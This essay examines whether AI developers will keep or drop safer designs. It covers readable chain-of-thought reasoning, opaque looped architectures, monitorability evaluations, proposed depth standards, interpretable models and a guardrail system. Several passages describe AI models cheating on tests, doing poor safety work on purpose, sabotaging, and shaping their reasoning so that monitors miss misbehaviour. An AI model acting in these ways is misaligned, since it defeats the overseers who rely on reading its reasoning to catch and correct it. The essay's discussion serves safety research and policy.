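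Buyers presumably choose promising drugs, so some of this success would have happened without them. The main comparison also combines buyers that had a competing drug with the many that did not. Large companies may well rescue a good number of projects while ending a few that threaten them. Selling to a large developer could likewise give a start-up with a safer AI design the computing power to build that design at full scale.

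### The European Commission's search for suspect deals

The European Commission hired outside researchers to find out which particular deals might have been killer acquisitions. *Ex-post evaluation* (Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues, 2024) examined pharmaceutical deals from 2014 to 2018, including licences and research agreements as well as purchases of whole companies.

They first looked for deals that brought together two drug projects with the same use and mechanism. Next they checked whether either project had stopped, treating two years without activity as a sign that it had, and set aside cases with an apparent technical or clinical reason for stopping. They then used a statistical program to try to identify the features of the most suspicious deals. Finally, pharmaceutical and business experts read company announcements, trade articles and technical reports on some of the deals.

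The researchers started with 6,315 deals and had enough information on 3,193. Of these, 240 involved an overlap, and in 183 of the 240 at least one of the overlapping projects later stopped. After they removed the cases with an apparently innocent reason, 92 deals remained. Experts cleared only three more, because the supposedly abandoned drugs were still in development. That left 89 deals deserving further scrutiny, or about 18 a year, including between three and four mergers or acquisitions a year.

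The 89 deals are only suspected killer acquisitions, and anywhere from none to all of them could be real ones. Experts read the documents for only about 55% of the deals that reached the last step. For those deals, they usually could not tell from public information whether the two drugs really competed, whether the project had a hidden technical problem, or whether the deal had changed anyone's plans. The statistical program did not help to separate killer acquisitions from other deals. The counts cover only deals with an overlap, so they do not show how often projects stop after other deals.

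If all 89 were killer acquisitions, they would be 2.8% of the deals with enough information. This is lower than Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, but the figures are hard to compare because the Commission's researchers included many types of deal and left out projects that had not yet reached human trials. They found that the suspicious mergers and acquisitions tended to involve drugs in late development and markets with few competitors, which agrees with the American results.

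### Why disk-drive makers were slow to switch

Killer acquisitions involve other people's inventions, but more often a firm decides when to make a new product itself. The economist Mitsuru Igami studied that decision using yearly reports on the hard-disk drive industry, which Christensen had also written about. Across four changes in drive size, only about half of the established firms ever switched, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

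*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) focuses on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. Both sizes went into desktop computers, so a firm that introduced the smaller drive was competing with its own larger one. Cannibalization would delay the introduction, while the incentive to pre-empt rivals would hasten it. The firm's costs of switching, which might be higher or lower than a newcomer's, could also affect the timing.

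Igami separated these forces by building a model of the whole industry. The first step was to use prices and sales to estimate how readily computer makers replaced one drive with the other, and from this what a firm would earn with any given number of competitors. Igami then estimated the cost of switching by finding the value that best explained why each firm switched, waited or left the market when it did. Once the model roughly reproduced the industry's history, Igami removed one force at a time and ran it again.

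The table gives the gap between the shares of newcomers and established firms that had adopted the new drive, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Simulation | How Igami changed the model | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Actual conditions | No change | 10.3 |
| No cannibalization | Split each established firm into two independent businesses, one for each drive | 5.3 |
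| No pre-emption | Made firms ignore their own effect on what rivals would do | 16.5 |
| No cost advantage | Gave established firms and newcomers the same switching cost | 51.7 |

Cannibalization accounts for about half of the delay. The published version of the study, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2017), raises that share to at least 57%. Pre-emption worked in the opposite direction, and without it the gap would have been 59% wider. In the model, an established firm's chance of switching to the new drives in a given year rose to 37% as demand for them took off in 1988. It then fell to 1%, because about a dozen firms were already making the drives and another firm would have earned little.

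Igami estimated that switching cost established firms less than half as much as it cost newcomers, which is surprising because many accounts blame bureaucracy or habit for making it harder for established firms. Newcomers' costs included the price of entering the business, most of which they could recover by selling up, so they may still have been better at the engineering. Even so, the estimates suggest that established firms which looked sluggish were largely protecting their profits. That supports the replacement effect over Christensen's view that they were making a mistake. The simulation without cannibalization does support his advice to set up a separate unit, since the separate business ignored the old drive's profits and switched much sooner.

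The percentages are uncertain, though the direction of each effect is probably more reliable. Igami could not calculate reliable margins of error for the switching costs, and the model assumes that firms foresaw how demand and production costs would develop over 18 years. It also counts an outside company as a potential entrant only once that company had announced a drive. This leaves out companies that considered the market and never tried, which makes newcomers look quicker than they were.

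### Experiments on competition and investment

In real industries, competition and innovation affect each other, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of competition. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers set the rules of the market. Participants act as firms, decide how much to spend on research, and earn money based on the results.

In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments in which successful research moved a firm's technology up one step. They increased competition by cutting what two firms earned when their technology was level. Suppose a firm earns 10 when it is a step ahead and nothing when it is behind. If level firms earn 4 each, one of them gains 6 by pulling ahead. If fiercer competition leaves them with 1 each, pulling ahead gains it 9, but a firm that is behind gains only 1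 by catching up, instead of 4.

Participants responded in this way, with fiercer competition making level firms spend significantly more on research and firms that were behind spend less. The level firms' response is a simple form of the replacement effect. The response of the firms that were behind suggests why a developer that has fallen behind might give up on an expensive improvement that the leaders would still pursue.

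"More competition" can also mean more competitors, which may have the opposite effect. In *Competition and innovation* (Darai, Sacco and Schmutzler, 2010), participants first chose how much to invest in a cheaper production process and then competed to sell the product. They invested less when there were four firms than when there were two. But they invested more when firms competed by setting prices than when they competed by choosing how much to produce, even though price competition usually drives profits down further. A government that wanted more research from AI developers could therefore get a different result by adding another developer than by making the existing ones compete harder on price.

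These experiments establish cause and effect better than the industry studies do, but in a much simpler setting. Participants knew what success would earn them, and every successful project was an improvement. Nobody had to decide whether to replace a profitable product with one that customers might like less.

### Applying the evidence to AI

The same limitation applies, in a milder form, to the drugs and the disk drives. Overlapping drugs were potential substitutes of similar or better quality, and the 3.5-inch drive eventually took over the desktop market. A safer AI design may be weaker than the agent it would replace. If few customers would switch to it, a start-up selling it poses little threat to an established developer, which then has no reason to buy the start-up to close it. An absence of killer acquisitions in AI would therefore not mean that developers were willing to adopt safer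 designs.

The drug results become more relevant if a safer design improves until it is good enough for most work. Even then, cannibalization should be a weaker obstacle for AI developers than for a monopolist, because the effect in drugs appeared only in markets with very few rival products, and several companies now sell capable AI agents. The desire to pre-empt rivals should also push AI developers to move early, as it did disk-drive makers, but only towards designs that customers want.

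Suppressing a design would also be harder in AI, where patents give weaker protection than they do for drugs. Large technology companies often buy start-ups mainly for their staff, so a project that stops after a purchase may have stopped because the buyer mainly wanted the people. Drug companies must register many of their trials publicly, which is how the Commission's researchers could tell that a project had stopped. AI developers have no comparable register, so killer acquisitions among them would be harder to count.

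## Readable reasoning: what it costs and whether developers will keep it

Gilead's second HIV drug, Liggett's cigarette and the table-saw brake all had to displace a product that was already selling. Readable reasoning, by contrast, is already on sale, in the chain of thought that leading models write before they answer. Developers would have to give it up to switch to opaque reasoning. The pressure to switch comes from competitors rather than from cannibalization, because the new model would replace the old one and sell better. If one developer gains by dropping readable text, keeping it will be expensive for the others.

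### Why models write out their reasoning

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, it converts the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a fixed stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the previous layer's output. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that researchers use "depth" to mean the amount of thinking a model can do in one pass, and that even frontier models cannot solve a complex problem in a single pass.

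Suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and the model can do ten steps in one pass. It then needs about 100 passes and has to carry its intermediate results from each pass to the next. In a transformer, the standard design, the last layer's output can get back to the first layer only as a written token. So the model writes down its intermediate results and reads them on the next pass.

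People can usually read a model's chain of thought because the model first learned to predict human writing, so its words start out with their ordinary meanings. Developers then train it to reach correct answers. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalize what the model writes along the way. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), defends this policy in *An Alien Mind*, arguing that if training judges only the outcome, the model has no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of its reasoning. OpenAI has hidden the raw chain of thought from customers since its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to make the text presentable.

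An opaque architecture lets the model carry its results forward without writing them down. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) describes looped transformers, in which numbers go through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. COCONUT, a research design from Meta, goes further and feeds the model's internal numbers back into its first layer in place of a token. The model could then reason for a thousand steps without writing anything a person could read.

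### How much a monitor gains from the reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. In some evaluations, the question is whether a single change to the task, such as an added hint, affected the answer. In others, the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the question is which one the model used. In the rest, the question is about a property of the result, such as whether a program does its job or only passes the tests by cheating.

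The researchers' score for the monitor was roughly the share of real cases it caught multiplied by the share of innocent cases it cleared. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. They also did better when the model wrote more. The advantage matters most where an action looks innocent. For example, if a model does poor work on safety research, its actions alone may not show whether it tried.

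Monitors did badly, however, on one test of whether a model was trying to please the user, even when they could read its reasoning. All the tests are also artificial, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Reading the reasoning helps least with harm that takes little reasoning, such as carelessly deleting the wrong folder.

### The monitorability tax

OpenAI also tested whether a developer could get more readable reasoning by using more computing power. It trained a family of models with up to a hundredfold difference in the computing power used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It then compared how easy the models were to monitor when they performed equally well on science, mathematics and programming questions. A smaller model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor because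 more of its work appeared in the text. But it needed more computing power to answer each question. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax.

In its account of the study, OpenAI calls the loss of capability "small" but gives no percentage for it or for the extra computing. To illustrate the tax with invented numbers, suppose a large model answers a question in 1,000 tokens, using 1 unit of computing. The computing needed for each token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so a model a quarter of the size that needs 8,000 tokens to do equally well uses 2 units. With those 2 units, the developer could instead have let the large model write 2,000 tokens, which would probably make it somewhat more capable than the small one but harder to monitor. Choosing the small model therefore means either spending more money or giving up some capability.

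If the developer charged $10 for a task and spent $3 of that on computing, doubling the computing would cut its margin from $7 to $4. That is a lot to give up for a benefit the customer may not notice. Customers might also wait longer, which OpenAI did not count. The finding is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one model did not fit the trend.

Developers may be able to get some of the same benefit for less money. OpenAI found that a model was easier to monitor when its researchers asked the model follow-up questions about its answer and read the reasoning it then wrote. A developer could do this only for suspicious cases and pay nothing extra for the rest.

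### What opaque reasoning offers

According to Kahn, studies have found that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. In the example above, that would cut the computing cost from $3 to between $0.30 and $1.50 and raise the margin from $7 to between $8.50 and $9.70. Kahn does not name the studies, and the savings may be smaller in frontier models than in research models. Still, developers would find even a 50% saving hard to turn down when, as Kahn reports, many business customers are complaining about their AI bills.

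Opaque reasoning also makes it harder for competitors to copy a model by training their own on its reasoning text. This is a weaker reason to switch, since a developer can already withhold the text, as OpenAI does.

The effect on capability is harder to measure, because no developer has published a comparison of two frontier models that differ only in this respect. The nearest evidence comes from tests in which models must answer without writing anything first. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such a test on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, using competition mathematics. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra could solve half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, could solve half of those that take 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training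 data. A separate test, in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, used chains of simple arithmetic and found a roughly fourfold gap, compared with nearly ninefold in AISI's test.

Both figures reflect everything that changed between the two models, including better pretraining, so they don't isolate the gain from opaque reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that certain architectural changes improve reasoning without written text, as does better pretraining.

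### Whether a leading developer has deployed it

Just before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used a looped design in part of the model. Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, as saying that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes his statement that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023.

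That rules out anything like a thousand hidden steps, but still allows a significant increase in depth. Redwood Research, the AI safety organization, thinks OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep. Redwood estimates that depth would otherwise grow by about 22% a year, so doubling would normally take three to four years.

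Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it sets. If OpenAI uses a little looping and saves money, a competitor may use more. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made the same point to Pachocki.

Google DeepMind has released a text model, DiffusionGemma, that does carry opaque numbers from one step of its work to the next. It repeatedly refines a whole passage instead of writing it word by word. Google DeepMind's researchers argue that they can often work out what the numbers represent. Redwood Research considers this kind of interpretation valuable but doubts that it can fully replace readable reasoning, especially in larger models. DiffusionGemma is not Google's flagship, so no leading developer is yet known to sell a frontier model that does its long reasoning in opaque form, though one apparently sells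 a model that has moved part of the way.

### Losing readability without giving it up

A model's reasoning can become less useful to a monitor even if the developer keeps the same basic design. In its evaluations, OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mostly because Astra wrote less and left out evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote as much as Sol, but it remained in a few tests. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

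AISI also found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. This is a bad sign because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also do so for its own purposes. Only six months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had reported the opposite.

It is unclear how much of the decline came from Astra's architecture. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture did not cause the increase in control, but this does not rule out an effect on monitorability. Redwood Research says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. Pachocki names three other causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also better at managing their own reasoning,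 and better pretraining lets them do more without written reasoning.

If Pachocki is right, a promise to keep today's architecture would slow the loss of readable reasoning but not prevent it. OpenAI's November study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable. AISI reached a similar view from its own tests of unreleased models (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

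OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because it judged the model better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but a model that is harder to monitor could receive fewer flags because the monitor misses more misbehaviour. OpenAI now monitors every use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls a significant computing cost, so it is evidently willing to pay for an added safeguard.

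Further training may reverse some of the loss in monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. This improved monitorability in all three models they tried, whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, for example because training had compressed it. The reward does not depend on a monitor's verdict, which avoids teaching the model to satisfy the monitor. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a frontier model, or how much it would cost.

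### What developers have promised

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from several AI companies and other institutions, jointly warned that readable reasoning could easily disappear. They called for research into how to measure it and which architectures would damage it. Pachocki was a co-author. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) points out that the group asked developers to report the kind of change that OpenAI's critics were now complaining about.

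In April 2026, OpenAI released most of its monitorability evaluations for other developers to use and promised to publish its own results in the reports that accompany new frontier reasoning models. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says this will continue as long as chain-of-thought monitoring "remains an important layer" of OpenAI's safety strategy. OpenAI kept the promise with Astra, even though the results were unflattering. But the condition would allow OpenAI to stop reporting once it no longer relied on readable reasoning, which is when outsiders would most want the results.

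The second promise came with Astra. OpenAI said it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It did not specify the limit. The promise does not commit OpenAI to keeping the chain of thought, because the company also said it might maintain monitoring by other means, such as reading a model's internal activity.

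Other developers disclose varying amounts. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers report four indicators: whether the reasoning reads naturally, whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, how much misbehaviour a monitor detects, and how much more the monitor detects by reading the reasoning. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them reported all four. At least one developer had reported each indicator, though, so none of the indicators is too difficult or too secret to publish.

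### "All else equal"

The closest thing to a common industry position is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a set of recommendations from the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers founded to work on safety. It advises developers to prefer, "all else equal", architectures that need to write out long chains of thought, until researchers can learn as much by examining a model's internal workings.

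All else is almost never equal in this choice, since developers consider an opaque architecture only if it is cheaper or more capable. A developer that adopted looping to halve its computing costs could therefore say that it had followed the recommendation. When the news about Astra broke, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. The Forum's advice had not included such a red line.

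The Forum does say developers should count the harm to monitoring as a significant disadvantage of opaque designs. For example, a developer might turn down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. The Forum doesn't say what to do when the gain is large. It also says other considerations may override its recommendations. Its example is a training method that might improve safety, but the wording doesn't exclude cost or competition.

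### A rule about design or a rule about results

After the news about Astra, Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications. AI safety researchers disagree about what such a standard should require. It could restrict architecture, with developers agreeing not to train models that do long reasoning in opaque form. Or it could require a result. In one version, developers would use a model, even internally, only if determined testing showed that it could not carry out serious sabotage without a monitor catching it.

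The best argument for requiring a result is that it directly addresses the danger of opaque reasoning, which is that it could make sabotage harder to detect. If a developer found a reliable way to read a model's internal numbers, a ban on opaque reasoning would sacrifice cheaper computing for no benefit. A required result also covers losses of readability that have nothing to do with architecture, which on Pachocki's account are most of the problem. A developer that failed the test could improve its monitors, change its training or go back to a more readable design. People who disagree about whether opaque reasoning is harmful could accept the same rule, because the test would show who was right.

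The best argument for restricting architecture is that the restriction applies before the developer pays for training. A developer can test a model only after paying to train it, and by then wants to sell it. The test would involve many judgements, such as how hard to push the model and how closely the test resembles real use, and the developer would be tempted to make each one in its own favour. Going back to a readable design would mean repeating the training. Whether a design complies with a restriction is a much simpler question.

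Two further points support the restriction. Someone reading a chain of thought may notice kinds of misbehaviour that researchers hadn't thought to test for. The damage might also build up over several generations of models. The first opaque model might be no harder to monitor than its predecessor, and by the time the trend was clear, the developer could have built its whole business around the new design.

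On the other hand, evidence of harm is more likely than a prediction of harm to persuade a company to drop a design. But Astra gives some support to the worry about timing. OpenAI measured a decline, published it and released the model. That decision may have been right, but it suggests that a disappointing result after training will rarely stop a release unless the developer has set a passing threshold beforehand.

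A developer could accept both rules. A limit on architecture would cover the sudden change that researchers fear most and give them time to develop other ways of reading a model. The required result would cover gradual losses. Developers that wanted to agree with one another on either rule would also have to consider antitrust law.

### Publishing a measure of hidden depth

A limit on architecture needs a definition of how much opaque reasoning a design allows. Google DeepMind researchers proposed one called opaque serial depth, and Redwood Research has turned it into a more detailed standard. It counts the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that a system can perform between one piece of readable text and the next. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

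D = L × (4 log₂ w + log₂ s + 17)

where L is the number of layers, w is the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) and s is the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms appear because a computer can add numbers in pairs, so a sum of 8,192 numbers takes only 13 rounds. A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600.

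| Design | Depth |
|---|---|
| Standard model with 100 layers | 8,600 |
| The same model at twice the width | 9,000 |
| The same model with all its layers run twice | 17,200 |
| The same model with 1,000 steps of fully opaque reasoning | 8,600,000 |

Making a model wider barely changes its depth, but opaque reasoning multiplies it. Redwood Research found no open-source model with a readable chain of thought whose depth exceeded 17,000. A limit on depth could therefore allow years of ordinary growth and still exclude the designs that cause most concern. Looped models are harder to classify because they look like ordinary growth when they use only a few loops.

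Under Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), developers would publish the depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that never go on sale. The proposal does not call for a limit on depth. Outside evaluators would verify the figures, and could do so without seeing the architecture by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. Developers would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability, and share their evidence about monitorability with outside experts, perhaps every six months.

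Depth is easier to verify than monitorability, and a developer can calculate it before training begins. But it measures only what a design makes possible. It would not detect that a model wrote less or that its reasoning had become garbled, so it would miss much of what OpenAI reported about Astra. Depth can also overstate how much reasoning a design could hide. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, scores high largely because of a repeated calculation on 16 numbers that could not conceal any reasoning. Redwood Research accepts this is a flaw in the definition and presents depth as a complement to direct tests.

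The main benefit of publication for developers might be learning what their competitors are doing. A company that keeps its models' reasoning readable despite the drawbacks can't easily tell whether its competitors do the same, and a rumour that one of them has stopped could be enough to make it stop too. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Verified figures would make false alarms less likely, but they would also make it clear if a competitor really had stopped.

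## Interpretable and non-agentic designs: how far behind they are

A developer can hold back a safer design only if a workable one exists. Readable reasoning is workable, because leading models already use it. Interpretable and non-agentic designs are less advanced. Researchers have built language models that are interpretable by construction, but only small and medium-sized ones, and the best-known non-agentic system has not yet reached the market.

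### Removing most of the connections

An ordinary language model is hard to interpret partly because its neurons, the small units that pass numbers to one another, each have many connections and respond to a mix of unrelated things. One explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons that also help represent other concepts.

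In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to keep models from spreading a concept across many neurons. They trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights (the numbers that set the strength of each connection) and changed the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Having so few connections makes it harder for a model to spread a concept widely.

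The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit made the model much worse at the task.

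One circuit closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the model uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The complete circuit has nine connections.

Another circuit computes how deeply lists are nested in a program by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the list wrongly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. An explanation that predicts a new failure is much better evidence of understanding than one that merely sounds right.

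*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run, because chips are good at multiplying full grids of numbers and save little time when most of the numbers are scattered zeros. In the earlier example of a developer that charged $10 for a task and spent $3 on computing, even the lower figure would raise the computing bill to $300, so a company with no existing product would turn the design down too. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement but think such models "are unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

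Readability is also limited. The researchers spent about a day on each circuit they explained, and they had chosen tasks that looked simple. They have not yet found a way to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They suggest using sparse models as research tools, for example by training one to match an ordinary model on a narrow behavior such as deception and then studying the sparse version.

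### Routing answers through named concepts

In February 2026, the start-up Guide Labs released a much larger model that takes a less drastic approach. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes the model as the first interpretable one that can trace any token it writes to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data.

The full technical account is in Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. In its last step, an ordinary model converts a list of internal numbers into a score for every token that could come next. Steerling-8B first splits the list into three parts, so the score for each token is

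score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The sum is exact, so anyone can see how much each concept added to a given word. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the concepts that contributed most to part of the answer included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

To get the named concepts, Guide Labs had an AI system tag millions of documents, merged the tags into 33,732 labels and trained a second system to apply them to more than a trillion tokens of training text. Steerling-8B also learned roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts to cover what the labels missed. People can often work out afterwards what these represent. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spelling and the word "you" in six languages.

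The model has 8 billion weights and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The main training run took about 21 days on 320 chips. The table compares it with ordinary models of about the same size, using scores that Guide Labs collected. The average covers seven tests.

| Model | Released | Average score | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 2026 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
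| LLaMA2 7B | 2023 | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2023 | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 2024 | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 2024 | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2024 | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2025 | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |

Steerling-8B does slightly better than the 2023 models and clearly worse than the later ones, so it was about two years behind ordinary models of its size when it came out. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing, which accounts for some of the gap. The gap to the products developers sell is far larger, and nobody could sell Steerling-8B as a substitute for Claude Code. It solved 8.5% of the short programming exercises in the HumanEval test, while leading models were solving about 90% in 2024.

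### How much of Steerling-8B people can read

On average, named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88% of the model's scores, and the unreadable remainder for the rest. Guide Labs tried removing the remainder to force everything through concepts, but the model lost too much ability. This is a small but direct example of an alignment tax.

The concepts also come in only at the end of the model. Before them, a large network much like any other computes what to say, and the concept scores don't show how. The scores can show that "Risk and Danger" pushed the model towards a word, but not why that concept scored highly. For an agent that carries out a long plan, those reasons would usually matter more than which concept was involved.

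A forum post about the release, also called *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts actually affecting its decisions. The model's design partly addresses this objection, since the concepts are terms in the sum that produces each word. In Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), suppressing certain concepts steered the model away from giving instructions for explosives. But a concept's number could still carry information that its name doesn't suggest. To reduce this risk, Guide Labs fed in the correct labels in place of the model's own estimates for much of the training.

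The choice of concepts limits what a safety team could learn. Nearly all of the 33,732 labels are topics, over a third of them scientific, and only eight concern alignment. Controlling the model through its concepts has also not yet proved better than prompting it. In a test with 72 concepts, describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.156 out of 2 on a combined measure of relevance and fluency. Direct control scored 1.020, and 1.148 after further training designed to improve this control.

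### Does interpretability have to cost accuracy?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain opaque models and use interpretable ones instead. She called it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. One of her main examples was COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. A list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

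Rudin argues that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to read. The best evidence for this comes from tables in which each column already means something, such as a person's age. A language model starts with tokens and has to form its own concepts. A readable model may still exist among the equally good ones, but it may be too expensive to find. For example, the sparse models can match small ordinary models in accuracy but cost at least 100 times as much to run.

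Steerling-8B is the best evidence so far that the claim extends to language models. Guide Labs trained several sizes of model with and without the concept layer and found that the penalty stayed small and did not grow with computing power. Its measures of readability also improved. The layer makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's weights, and Guide Labs expects it to fall below 1% in a frontier model.

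These results are encouraging but not conclusive. The largest of the test models used only about 1/250 of the computing that went into Steerling-8B, which predicted text somewhat worse than the trend implied. In the smallest models, the concept layer took up most of the weights. As Guide Labs acknowledges, this made them unusually weak and exaggerated how quickly the design improves with size. The finding also covers only a partly interpretable model. Nobody has built a large language model that is both fully interpretable and competitive, so Rudin's claim has not held for these models in its full sense, but partial interpretability may reduce performance only modestly.

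### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build a non-agentic system called Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, the system is meant to have no goals or memory of its own and to only make honest predictions about the world.

Bengio and colleagues had set out the idea in a paper earlier in 2025. One part of the system would propose theories that might explain the available evidence. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability and not just the most likely answer. The probability that an action causes harm would be

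P(harm) = the sum, over all theories, of P(theory) × P(harm if that theory is true)

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder. There is a 90% chance that the folder holds temporary files, in which case the risk of harm is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it holds the only copy of some customer records, in which case the risk is 60%. The overall risk is 0.09% + 6%, or about 6.1%. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and allow the deletion.

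LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first as a monitor for agents such as Claude or Gemini. It would estimate the chance that each action will cause harm and block the action if the risk is above a set threshold. In the terms used so far, that makes it an added safeguard, even though the system is a new design. It would compete with the monitors that developers already run, such as the one that checks GPT-6 Astra's use of tools, rather than with the agents that bring in their revenue. A developer would have little reason to suppress it and might well buy it.

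Whether developers buy the guardrail will depend on its error rate. Suppose 10 out of every 10,000 actions are harmful, and the guardrail catches nine of them but also wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would stop about 100 harmless actions for every nine harmful ones. A bank might accept that for payments, but a programmer whose agent kept stopping would probably turn the guardrail off.

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so in late 2026 it had nothing to compare with an ordinary model. Its central technical claim also needs testing, because a system that learns to predict people and other AI systems has to represent their goals. LawZero will have to show that none of those goals influence the system's answers.

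### Would customers turn tools into agents?

Even if Scientist AI works, it may not last in a competitive market. Gwern Branwen made this argument about non-agentic AI in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Customers want the work done, and a person who must approve every step slows it down. If a task takes 500 steps and someone spends 30 seconds checking each one, the checks take more than four hours. A company that lets its system act without checks will finish much sooner. Branwen adds that agents should become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to look up, what to try and what to learn from.

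It is also easy to turn a prediction system into an agent. Someone could ask the system which action would most likely achieve a goal, use a short program to carry it out, report the result and ask again. The prediction system would still have no goals, but the whole arrangement would behave like an agent.

Anthropic's business customers already spend far more on agents than on chat, so the part of the argument about demand looks right. It is a strong reason to doubt that a developer could replace its agents with a system that only gives advice. It is a weaker objection to a guardrail, which lets customers keep their agents, or to a system whose customers only want answers. A drug company, for example, might pay a great deal to know which of 1,000 molecules is most likely to work, and its own staff would run the experiments anyway.

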